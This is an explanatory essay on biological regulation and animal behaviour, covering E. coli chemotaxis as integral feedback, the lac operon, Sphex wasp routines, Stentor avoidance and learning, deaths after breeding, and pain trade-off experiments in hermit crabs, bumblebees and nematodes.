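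Receptors on the surface of an E. coli cell control how often it tumbles. Active receptors cause a protein called CheY to pick up a phosphate group, detach from the receptor and attach to a motor, which then turns clockwise and makes the cell tumble. Sugar makes the receptors less active. A cell swimming toward more sugar therefore tumbles less often and swims straight for longer, so on average it moves up the gradient.

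This works only if the receptors can reset themselves. If their activity stayed low wherever there was sugar, a cell that had reached a fairly sweet region would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise in sugar would barely change its behavior. The reset depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more active. The enzyme CheR adds them, and the enzyme CheB removes them.

Let *m* be the amount of methylation and *A* the activity of the receptors. In the simplest model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *kA*. Then

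d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *kA* = *k*(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*), where *A*<sub>0</sub> = *r*/*k*.

*A*<sub>0</sub> is the resting activity. Suppose the sugar concentration rises and then stays at its new level:

1. The sugar pushes *A* below *A*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Now *A*<sub>0</sub> − *A* is positive, so *m* increases.
3. The extra methyl groups make the receptors more active, so *A* rises again.
4. Methylation goes on increasing for as long as *A* is below *A*<sub>0</sub>. It can stop only when d*m*/d*t* = 0, and that requires *A* = *A*<sub>0</sub>.

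The equation for d*m*/d*t* does not include the sugar concentration. So activity settles at the same value at any steady concentration that methylation can compensate for, and only the amount of methylation differs.

To see how fast this happens, suppose activity is simply methylation minus the effect of the sugar, *A* = *m* − *L*. For constant *L*, the gap then shrinks exponentially:

*A*(*t*) − *A*<sub>0</sub> = (*A*(0) − *A*<sub>0</sub>)e<sup>−*kt*</sup>

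If *A*<sub>0</sub> is 1, *k* is 0.1 per second, and the sugar suddenly reduces activity to 0.4, the gap is 0.6 at first, about 0.22 after ten seconds and 0.03 after thirty. As the gap closes, methylation rises by a total of 0.6, which exactly cancels the effect of the sugar.

Engineers use the same equation and call it integral control, because the correction is proportional to the sum of all past errors:

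*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *k*∫(*A*<sub>0</sub> − *A*) d*t*

In a car's cruise control, *m* would be the throttle and *A* the speed. On a hill, the throttle keeps opening until the car is back at the chosen speed, then stays open after the error is gone. The sweating in the earlier example has no such memory of past error, so some error has to remain. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations*, a paper on control circuits in cells, credits Yi and colleagues with showing that chemotaxis adapts by integral feedback in the engineers' sense, so in this respect *E. coli* is more like a well-designed machine than a sweating runner is.

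This result requires that the rate at which methylation changes not depend directly on *m*. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination*, a mathematical study of another bacterium, states this assumption explicitly. If methyl groups also fell off by themselves at a rate *δm*, activity would settle at *A*<sub>0</sub> − *δm*/*k*, which is slightly too low and drops further as the background rises. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that exact adaptation may be extremely rare and that a close approximation may be good enough for a living cell.

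Real cells are also more complicated than the model. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, notes that one *E. coli* has more than 10,000 chemoreceptors and several flagella, and compares describing its behavior as runs and tumbles to studying humans and recording only walking and standing. Most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complex pathways, according to Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*. A swimming cell's movement also changes how much sugar reaches it, so its background is seldom constant. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, note that this can keep the sensors operating away from their resting state.

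This loop keeps *A*, the activity of a sensor, constant, not the cell's supply of energy. A fully adapted cell has the same receptor activity in a uniformly poor medium as in a uniformly rich one, and would tumble just as often. This constancy keeps the cell sensitive to the next change. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the response depends on the proportional change, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as one from 100 to 110. The equation fully describes the adaptation, but explaining why adaptation is useful to the bacterium requires looking at the rest of the cell.

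### Stability and regulation

*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) argues that biologists use the word "regulation" for two different things. One is dynamic stability, in which a disturbance spreads through a network of reactions and the reactions compensate for one another. For example, an enzyme may start a chain of reactions whose final product can bind to the enzyme and slow it down, so that when the product accumulates, less of it forms. This is negative feedback, but the paper does not count it as regulation, because the controlling enzyme is also one of the working parts of the chain.

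They reserve "regulation" for control by a separate subsystem that the cell has made for the purpose. They give five requirements:

1. The cell itself produces the subsystem.
2. The subsystem works independently of the rate at which the cell produces it.
3. Particular changes inside or outside the cell activate it.
4. It switches the cell from one way of working to another.
5. The new way of working copes with the change.

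Chemotaxis qualifies because CheY acts by changing its shape and what it binds to, not by becoming more or less abundant. Another example is the set of genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. A repressor protein blocks these genes unless lactose is present, and a cell needs only about four copies of it. A second protein, CAP, has to help start the genes, and it does so only when glucose is scarce. Between them, these two switches give glucose priority, because the cell gets energy from it more efficiently:

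| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Does the cell make the lactose enzymes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Blocks the genes | Inactive | No |
| Present | Present | Releases them | Inactive | No |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks the genes | Active | No |
| Absent | Present | Releases them | Active | Yes |

Bich and colleagues argue that dedicated switches make complex cells possible. The larger a network is, the longer it takes to compensate for a disturbance through many local adjustments. A switch can quickly select a response that already works.

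A thermostat meets most of the requirements on the list. It is separate from the heating it controls, a particular change activates it, it switches the heating between two states, and the new state copes with the cold. It clearly fails only the first requirement, since the heating doesn't produce the thermostat. It also fails the fifth if "copes" means that the response helps to maintain the system itself, as Bich and colleagues intend. Organisms therefore share the feature of a separate controller with machines. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought so decades earlier, according to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*. He held that an organism's primary regulation comes from the interaction of all its processes, and that "machine-like" feedback is added later, but he saw no strict border between the two. Similarly, Bich and colleagues call the self-inhibiting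 enzyme a borderline case.

In a later paper, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020), in *Glycemia Regulation*, apply the same approach to blood sugar. In the textbook loop, high blood sugar causes the pancreas to release insulin, which moves sugar into muscle and fat, while low blood sugar causes it to release glucagon, which makes the liver release sugar. They accept that this diagram is useful to doctors, but make four complaints about it:

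- It gives each function a definite location, although one organ may have several functions and several organs may share one.
- It puts every part on the same level, as links in a chain.
- It doesn't encourage anyone to look for other influences, such as the gut and the nervous system.
- It assumes a normal range without explaining what sets it.

A better diagram could deal with the first three. The last is more serious because it concerns the reference value, on which the comparison depends. A machine's designer or user chooses this value, but Bich, Mossio and Soto argue that for an organism, a steady blood sugar level is only a means of staying alive, so the level can change when staying alive requires it. Body temperature changes in this way during a fever.

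### Self-concern at several levels

In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) uses "self-concern" to mean a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states that let it keep maintaining itself. He does not mean a feeling or a belief about oneself. For example, an old person's organs may gradually lose this tendency while the person grows more concerned about staying alive.

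Sims considers three features necessary but not sufficient for self-concern in organisms. First, the organism takes in energy and materials and controls how it uses them to build and maintain itself. Second, the surfaces where it meets the world carry information about both the world and the organism at the same time. For example, pressure that stretches a cell's membrane affects signals about what is outside and about whether the membrane is close to tearing. A thermostat has no sensor that carries both kinds of information.

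The third feature is that the parts share a "common fate" with the whole. A liver cell keeps its own chemistry in balance and so helps to maintain the liver, which in turn keeps the cell's surroundings suitable for it. The same relation holds between the liver and the body. If all our cells started competing with one another for resources, Sims suggests, each might still look after itself as a bacterium does, but our organs and bodies no longer would. The parts don't always need self-concern. According to Sims, those inside a bacterium have none, but they last only as long as the cell keeps replacing them.

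A diagram of a single loop leaves out the common fate of part and whole, but their fates can differ. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers die, which is good for the hand but not for those cells. Such cases don't refute Sims, who requires only "some degree" of common fate, but he doesn't say how much is enough.

He also uses self-concern to explain anticipation, arguing that it is biologically intelligent only if the animal's need to keep itself going can influence it. He imagines a mouse that predicts exactly where a snake will strike but jumps to that spot every time, so it soon dies. This helps explain why allostasis involves more than forecasting. Releasing insulin before a meal is useful because it prepares the body for the food, whereas a pancreas that predicted the meal just as accurately but released glucagon would make things worse.

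### What "it is just a thermostat" keeps and drops

People who say that an organism is "just a thermostat" are right that it follows a control law, a rule that turns an error into a correction, as the equation for *E. coli* shows. The table lists the features that the comparison omits and whether engineers could build them into a machine.

| Feature | In organisms | In a simple thermostat | In other machines |
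|---|---|---|---|
| Control law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several loops that interact | Sweating, shivering and blood flow in the skin | No | Yes, in most large plants |
| Targets that the system moves | Fever, daily rhythms | No | Yes, by a program |
| Priorities among needs | Cooling against blood volume, glucose before lactose | No | Yes, but designers choose them and they need not serve the machine |
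| Parts that the system makes | Enzymes, membranes, sensors | No | Not from raw materials |

The last row is the most important, and it might change. Sims notes that robots can already assemble copies of themselves, but only from parts that people supply. Nobody has built an artificial metabolism yet, and he thinks it would be premature to decide whether one could give a machine concern for itself.

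### A complicated controller is still a controller

A deflationist can accept the whole table and reply that it only describes a more complicated controller. Engineers have standard names for most of these features. They call it a cascade when one controller sets another's target, and feedforward control when a controller anticipates a disturbance, like the furnace that starts when a window opens. Some industrial controllers also forecast the effects of their own actions and balance several goals. Nobody thinks an oil refinery cares about its own survival, even though it has thousands of interacting control loops and puts safety ahead of output.

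Machines can also have targets that nobody set. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* (2023) describes an electronic circuit modelled on temperature control in mammals. Temperature-sensitive artificial neurons drive a single effector, and the device settles at a set point that arises from the circuit as a whole and that the builders did not know in advance. If the lack of a preset target were a sign that an animal cares about its continued existence, it would also be a sign that this circuit does.

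The deflationist only has to claim that complexity alone does not produce care, and the refinery is a convincing example of that. A stronger objection would be that no number of feedback loops could produce care, because one loop does not care about anything and each added loop only adds another correction. This doesn't follow, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, as the brain of Jonas's pilot does.

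We can explain the refinery's priorities by what its owners want, but a body has no owner, so we explain a patient's fever by how it helps the body survive an infection. Someone who knew only the control law could not predict that an infection would raise an animal's target temperature rather than lower it. Natural selection explains the direction, as a deflationist can point out, but it favoured this response because it helped animals stay alive, so survival is still part of the explanation. That explanation still involves only mechanisms, and it gives no reason to think that a body's regulation of its own temperature feels like anything.

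Calling an organism "just a thermostat" makes two claims. The first is that its body works like a thermostat, which is wrong because bodies regulate themselves through many connected loops with shifting targets, not one loop with one dial. The second is that nothing beyond mechanism is involved, and the physiology is no evidence against that.

### Valence in single cells

Some biologists think that even a bacterium has the beginnings of something a thermostat lacks. In *Valuing what happens*, Lyon and Kuchling (2021) look for valence, how good or bad a state is for the system in it, in every kind of organism, including single cells. They argue that valence is central to life, which would quickly end without some ability to tell advantage from harm. They complain that research on emotion largely ignores simple animals and leaves out organisms without neurons entirely. They are more cautious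 about feeling, referring in their subtitle to valence "and (potentially) affect" and noting that researchers disagree about whether even animals with brains have emotions.

Other writers define "valence" in a way that makes this much harder to accept. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who describes valence as a kind of command within conscious experience, roughly "get more of this!" or "less of this!". By that definition, a bacterium has valence only if it is conscious. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux avoids the problem by talking about "survival circuits" instead. *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, a commentary on this debate, reports that LeDoux traces these circuits back to single-celled organisms, which can withdraw from harmful chemicals and take in nutritious ones. But he thinks we should not infer that other species have feelings like ours.

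Chemotaxis seems to support Lyon and Kuchling's claim only in part. The receptors sort chemicals into those that prolong a run and those that cut it short, and this sorting mostly matches what helps or harms the cell. But in the standard model, the pathway operates independently of metabolism, so it would steer a cell toward a useless chemical that fit the sugar receptor. This is a reason to distinguish what is good for the cell, which depends on how the cell maintains itself, from what merely attracts it, which depends on the shape of a receptor.

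The chemotaxis loop also doesn't detect every kind of harm. A cell that has adapted to a uniformly poor medium has normal receptor activity even if it is starving. A shortage of glucose instead acts through a protein called CAP, which can then help switch on the genes for digesting lactose. If a bacterium has something like hunger, it must lie in how such loops work together, because any one of them can be in balance while the cell runs out of food.

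## Observations of animals that follow fixed routines

People who think of animals as automata often cite a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses crickets with her sting and stores them there as food for her young. When she arrives with a cricket, she leaves it at the entrance, goes down alone, comes back up and drags the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was underground. She fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre did this forty times with the same wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

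### What the wasps did

In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) went back to Fabre's account and looked for later repeats of the test. Fabre himself had found exceptions. In another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the routine after two or three trials, seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. At a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the quick learners were a minority, although he had tested only a few colonies. That conclusion suited his belief that God had given each species its instincts.

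Later observers got mixed results too:

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Broke the routine after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei*, which hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repeats, then broke it |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
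| Walter Teschner, 1959 | One *Podalonia affinis* | 15 repeats, then grabbed the caterpillar before he could move it |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine |

Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She put the prey at 15 different places up to 8 cm from the entrance, in random order. Besides the wasps in the table, five gave up looking for their prey and four dropped out for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it. So the popular story is wrong about *Sphex* wasps in general, but some wasps do repeat themselves for as long as the test lasts. Keijzer's closing joke that wasps don't get stuck in an endless loop slightly overstates their flexibility.

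The repetition may also be more sensible than it looks. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the trip underground to turn round, so they can't skip it without learning a new movement. Brockmann thought that going in again was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Prey also moves when no experimenter has touched it. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it with her legs while she turned round.

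Baerends could make these wasps repeat their routine twenty times when bringing a caterpillar into the nest, but he found them impressively flexible about how many caterpillars to fetch. Each female looks after several nests at once. By swapping the caterpillars in artificial plaster nests, he showed that she checks on a larva and its food in a single visit, then adjusts how much she brings for the rest of that day and even the next.

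### How the exceptions disappeared

Keijzer also traced how later writers dropped the exceptions from the story. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold Fabre's experiment in a popular biology book, and added that the Peckhams' wasp had eventually dragged her prey straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, seems to have taken the story from them in 1963. He left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, and compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett then quoted Wooldridge's version to a much larger audience. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Dennett used it to describe the fear that humans might be sphexish too.

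Keijzer suggests that the wasp anecdote lasted because people with opposing views could use it. Fabre took the wasp's rigidity as a sign that instinct is nothing like the human mind. Wooldridge took it as a sign that a machine can produce behaviour that looks intelligent, and thought the same would be true of people. Neither had much reason to check whether the wasp was really so rigid.

The test is about providing for offspring. The cricket is food for the larva, and the mother loses only time and effort if the cricket never gets into the burrow. A wasp that stopped repeating the routine at once would show that she was somewhat flexible, but not that she cared about her own survival.

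### Loeb's caterpillars

The German-American physiologist Jacques Loeb explained much of animal behaviour by tropisms, movements that an outside force such as light, gravity or a chemical imposes on an organism. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the concept came from botany, where it described plants whose leaves turn until the light falls on them evenly.

Loeb's favourite case was the caterpillar of the brown-tail moth, which spends the winter in a nest on a shrub. When the weather warms, it leaves the nest and climbs to the tips of the branches, where the first leaves are opening, as if searching for food. Loeb put hungry caterpillars in closed glass tubes that pointed toward a window. They all crawled to the bright end and stayed there until they starved, even when he placed their favourite leaves close behind them.

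This is good evidence that the caterpillars don't climb in order to eat, since an animal looking for food should turn round when the food is behind it. The rule "go toward the light" predicts what they do both on the shrub and in the tube, while "find food" predicts it only on the shrub.

But when Loeb compared fed and unfed caterpillars from the same nest, he found that those that had eaten responded little or not at all to light. This is useful because a caterpillar that has finished the leaves at the top can then crawl down and look elsewhere. Loeb attributed the change to chemical effects of feeding, and he may well have been right. Even so, the caterpillar's response to light depends on whether it has eaten, so its behaviour is better adjusted to its needs than the phrase "forced movement" suggests.

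### Jennings's Stentor

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings studied a single cell that changes its behaviour while the stimulus stays the same. *Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped pond organism, just visible to the naked eye. It fixes its narrow end to debris, surrounds its lower half with a tube of mucus, and beats the tiny hairs (cilia) around its wide end to draw food toward its mouth. Jennings squirted grains of a red dye, carmine, into this current and reported a series of responses:

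1. At first the cell carries on as usual and swallows some of the grains.
2. It bends to one side, often several times.
3. It briefly reverses its cilia, which drives the grains away.
4. It contracts into its tube for about half a minute.
5. It contracts repeatedly and violently until it breaks its hold, then swims away and makes a new tube elsewhere.

Each step interrupts feeding more than the one before. When the cell stretched out after its first contraction and met the same grains again, it contracted at once instead of starting over by bending. Jennings concluded that its internal state had changed.

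He considered whether the cell might be tired. In a separate test he touched cells lightly with a glass rod. After a few contractions they stopped contracting and began to bend away instead, so they could still detect the rod. When he used stronger stimuli, they went on contracting for an hour or more, so they were still able to contract.

Jennings compared this to learning in higher animals because the cell's past changed its behaviour in a useful way. He also pointed out that the change seemed to last only a short time, which he considered a big difference.

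### The 2019 re-examination

Biologists stopped believing Jennings after Reynierse and Walsh failed to replicate his work in 1967. They could not get *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, a related species that prefers to swim, and the cells swam away as soon as the carmine arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the work with *S. roeseli* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*.

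Carmine rarely worked for them. They used plastic beads two thousandths of a millimetre across instead, in water with a little sodium azide, a toxic preservative. A fine glass needle released pulses of beads near a cell while a camera filmed it through a microscope. They made 57 recordings and found every response that Jennings had described, though few cells went through the whole series. Because bending and changes in the cilia often happened together, they counted these as one kind of response. They found three regularities:

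- All 44 cells that detached had contracted first.
- Of those 44, 30 had also bent or changed their cilia before detaching.
- Among cells that both contracted and showed one of the milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 cases out of 44.

If the order were random, the milder response should have come first about 22 times. The cells contracted more often overall than they bent or changed their cilia, so they are also unlikely to have picked each response independently with fixed odds. Something in the cell probably changes as the irritation continues.

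The last step is different. Dexter and colleagues plotted the share of these cells that were still attached after *k* contractions and found that it fell exponentially:

share still attached = e<sup>−0.689*k*</sup> = (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* = 1 − e<sup>−0.689</sup> ≈ 0.50.

About half the cells leave after the first contraction, a quarter remain after two and an eighth after three. This is what one would expect if each cell had an even chance of detaching after every contraction, regardless of how many times it had already contracted. So the cell seems to move from mild responses to stronger ones, but its detachment need not depend on a count of earlier failures. Jennings's description of a cell that tries one remedy after another fits the early responses better than it fits detachment.

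The experiment had some weaknesses. The experimenters chose when to give each pulse by watching the cell, and did not plan a control period for every cell. In 10 of 70 cases, footage from before the first pulse showed the cell making one of the responses, usually a milder one. The azide may also have built up over several pulses, making the stimulus stronger. That would weaken the evidence that the cell changes its response to an unchanged stimulus, but not the evidence for the order of the responses.

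The single-celled organism *Stentor coeruleus* has been useful for studying a simple kind of learning. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes a device that jolted these cells once a minute until they stopped contracting. The jolts seem to let calcium into the cell, which activates an enzyme that adds chemical tags to existing proteins and makes the cell less responsive. Drugs that block the production of new proteins made the cells learn faster; *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) identifies these drugs as cycloheximide and puromycin. When a trained cell divided, its daughter cells inherited what it had learned. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, has also found evidence that the species can learn to associate stimuli. He told Refractor that this surprised him because earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was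 controversial.

The chemistry fits Loeb's view and the learning fits Jennings's, but the two are compatible because a chemical mechanism can make a cell's response depend on its past. A cell that learns to ignore harmless jolts need not understand what a jolt is, or what would happen if it failed to avoid a dangerous one.

### Egg-rolling in geese

An animal with a large brain can behave more rigidly than *Stentor* in some situations. In 1938 the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back toward her, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping. If someone takes the egg after she has started, she usually still draws her empty bill all the way back to the nest.

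The goose's sideways movements mostly stop when the egg is gone, because they are negative-feedback corrections that depend on feeling the egg wobble. The pull toward the nest, once begun, continues without this feedback. One action can therefore combine a fixed part with a flexible one, and calling the whole goose rigid because of the fixed part would be misleading. Eggs don't normally vanish halfway to the nest, so a goose that always finishes the movement rarely wastes effort.

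### Routines that end the animal's life

Some inherited routines kill the animals that follow them. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small, mouse-like Australian marsupials, breed in a single season of a few weeks, and one mating can last many hours. Their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems fail and their stomachs and intestines bleed, and nearly all of them are dead soon after the season ends. Many females live long enough to raise their young. Males that researchers took into captivity before the season have outlived it, so old age alone does not explain the deaths.

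Pacific salmon such as the sockeye stop eating when they leave the sea to spawn. They use up their reserves on the journey upriver, their bodies deteriorate and they die within days or weeks of spawning. In 1961 the American researcher O. H. Robertson reported that he had castrated young kokanee, a form of sockeye that lives in lakes. Sexual maturation normally starts the process that kills these fish, and some of the castrated ones lived to about twice the usual age.

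A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out part of her abdomen. The detached sting keeps pumping venom. *Sphex* wasps have a smooth sting, which they can pull out and use again on another cricket. A worker bee uses her sting to defend the colony, and she normally has no offspring of her own that would benefit from her survival.

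These cases support an argument against treating survival as the basic goal of living things:

1. Natural selection favours inherited rules that leave more copies of the genes behind them.
2. Rules that keep an animal alive usually spread because a living animal can reproduce or help its relatives.
3. When staying alive conflicts with reproducing, selection can favour a rule that kills the animal.
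4. So evolved rules serve reproduction, and survival is only a means to it.
5. So an organism's basic goal cannot simply be its own continuation.

Invented figures can illustrate the third step. Suppose a cautious male *Antechinus* fathers four young this season and has a probability *s* of living to father four more next year. He can expect 4 + 4*s* young. A male that puts everything into one season fathers six and dies. The fatal strategy yields more young on average when 6 > 4 + 4*s*, that is, when *s* is below one half. A chance of survival that low is plausible for a small animal with many predators.

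The calculation is different for the bee because she gains no offspring by stinging. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping relatives if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the relatives are related to the helper, *b* is the number of extra offspring they have, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. For a worker that would probably never lay an egg that survived, *c* is close to zero. The colony goes without a few weeks of her work, which is a small loss if the sting drives off an animal that would have eaten the brood.

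### Are these cases only exceptions?

Those who hold that staying alive is an organism's primary goal can reply that most organisms spend most of their lives acting to stay alive, and that the exceptions benefit offspring or other relatives. Jaeger, who holds this view, explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives.

This reply is weak as it stands. The exceptions are not especially rare, since annual plants, mayflies and most octopuses also die after breeding once, and many other animals often take smaller risks for their young. More importantly, the benefit to relatives explains the deaths only if something other than the individual's survival decides which rules spread. That is what the argument claimed, so the reply gives up the view that evolved rules are ultimately for survival.

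However, the last step of the argument, which infers an organism's goal from what selection favoured, is also doubtful. The two can differ, as they do for people who use contraception. Robertson's castrated salmon could not reproduce, but they went on feeding and maintaining their bodies for years. Their ancestors' reproduction can explain why they had bodies that did this, but the salmon's own activity could still keep them alive when it could no longer lead to reproduction.

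Both sides are partly right because "basic goal" can mean two things. It can mean a goal that nearly all the others depend on, and survival is basic in this sense even for a sockeye, which has to stay alive for years before it can spawn. It can also mean the goal that takes priority when goals conflict, and survival is clearly not basic for the sockeye in that sense. This is compatible with a theory that derives an organism's goals from its self-maintenance, but the goal that takes priority must then have some other source.

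The male *Antechinus* may care whether he lives even though mating kills him. There is no reason to think he knows that mating will kill him, so he cannot be choosing to die. He may be as strongly motivated to escape from an owl as he is to mate. A parent who runs into a burning house is different because the parent understands the danger.

### What rigidity is evidence for

A wasp that responds to the fortieth displacement of her cricket exactly as she did to the first probably doesn't understand why she visits the burrow, or at least isn't using that understanding. This inference is not certain, because a parasite could in principle have entered the burrow each time. The inference is stronger for the goose, because nothing she does with an empty bill can bring back the egg. It is strongest for Loeb's caterpillars, which starved even though food was right behind them.

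A rigid response is not enough to conclude that nothing matters to these animals, since people who pull a hand away from a burn by reflex still mind the burn. It is also no evidence that the animals feel anything, since a simple machine can be just as rigid. Starvation was bad for the caterpillars in the sense that it destroyed them, whether or not they knew how to avoid it.

Moving a wasp's cricket is a poor way to find out what matters to her, because she never has to give anything up. A more informative test is to make an animal choose between avoiding harm and getting something else it wants, and see whether its choice depends on how much it has to give up.

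## Experiments on how animals weigh harm and learn to avoid it

Someone who picks up a hot dish may drop it at once if it is empty but hold on for a few painful seconds if it contains dinner. This is a motivational trade-off, a choice in which an animal accepts more harm for a larger reward, or gives up a reward to avoid harm. Enough heat triggers a simple reflex regardless of the food, while in a trade-off the response depends on both. Heat and food have no common unit, and Elwood (2012), in *Evidence for pain in decapod crustaceans*, infers that some central process must assess both before the animal can decide. Many researchers therefore consider a trade-off better evidence than a reflex that harm matters to an animal.

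The French physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals use pleasure and displeasure as a common unit for comparing harms and benefits. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats had to go through a cold tunnel to reach a drink sweetened with saccharin. They drank more if the tunnel was warmer or the drink was sweeter. The amounts changed smoothly, so Cabanac and a colleague could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness.

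### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and hardly ever leave one unless they have another to move into. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood put crabs into either flat periwinkle shells, which this species prefers, or grey top shells. They then gave each crab a one-second shock to the abdomen every two seconds, raising the voltage each time. Most crabs eventually got out. According to Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, they left the top shells at 14.99 volts on average and the preferred periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts.

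Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, notes that the crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both kinds of shell, which suggests that the periwinkle shells did not weaken the shocks. So the flinch looks like a reflex, while the decision to leave depended on what the crab would lose.

*Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (Elwood and Appel, 2009) reports a second experiment in which each crab received ten shocks at a constant 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Most crabs stayed in their shells, but again more left the less preferred shells. Elwood and Appel then offered an empty shell to those that had stayed. Shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. In a later experiment, shocked crabs still inspected a new shell less thoroughly 24 hours after the shocks. A reflex would not last that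 long, so the shocks seem to have lowered the value of the old shell.

The results with predators are less clear, and are weaker evidence than the shell experiments. When the water smelled of a predator, 41% of crabs left their shells, compared with 80% when it smelled of a harmless animal and 95% when it had no added smell. Elwood wrote in a 2012 review, before these results were published, that the crabs left at a higher voltage if they could smell a predator. The published study, *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (Magee and Elwood, 2016), found no difference in voltage. A strong dose of the harmless smell also kept crabs in their shells, so they may have been reacting partly to the strength of the smell rather than to danger.

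Some critics say that work on pain in fish and crustaceans relies on a few small studies. Elwood answers that the thirteen experiments his laboratory had published by 2021 used an average of 91.7 animals, ranging from 40 to 244. That answers the complaint about size, but most of the evidence on hermit crabs still comes from one laboratory.

### Bumblebees and hot feeders

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 foraging bees from eight colonies, one at a time. Each bee could choose among four feeders marked with pink or yellow squares. Two feeders of one colour held 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. At first all the feeders were at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, the two feeders that always held 40% stood on pads heated to 55 °C.

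When all the feeders held 40% sugar, heating some of them reduced their share of the bees' feeds from half to 30%, so the bees disliked the heat. The less sugar the alternative feeders held, the more often bees fed at the hot ones. Heat made their choices depend more strongly on the alternative's sugar content, although the statistical evidence for this was modest (*p* = 0.039, with 32 bees).

A bee cannot tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it. The average number of times a bee landed without feeding fell from 2.45 on its first trip to 1.09 on its last, which suggests that the bees had learned which colours or places to choose. In a follow-up that Brown and Birch mention, ten bees made similar choices when the feeders were empty. So the bees were probably weighing their memories of the feeders, whereas the hermit crabs were responding to ongoing shocks.

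A foraging bee carries most of its nectar home to the colony, so a bee that tolerates heat for better sugar may be risking injury to benefit its nestmates. Its choice is therefore not necessarily evidence that it cares about its own survival.

### A trade-off with 302 neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It crawls toward diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food, and away from chemicals that could damage it. If researchers put a harmful barrier between the worm and the diacetyl, the worm is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it is hungry.

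A very simple rule is enough to produce this behaviour. Let *O* be the strength of the odour and *B* the strength of the barrier. The worm crosses if

*aO* > *bB*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights that its neurons give to each signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *O* is 5, *B* is 3, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. The attraction is 5 and the repulsion is 6, so the worm turns back. If hunger lowers *b* to 1.5, the repulsion falls to 4.5 and the worm crosses. The ratio *b*/*a* works as an exchange rate between danger and food, although nothing in the rule represents either of them.

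In the worm, a pair of neurons called ASH detects the barrier and promotes retreat. According to *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a neuron called RIM makes ASH more responsive in well-fed worms by releasing the chemical tyramine. Hunger weakens this effect, much like lowering *b* in the equation.

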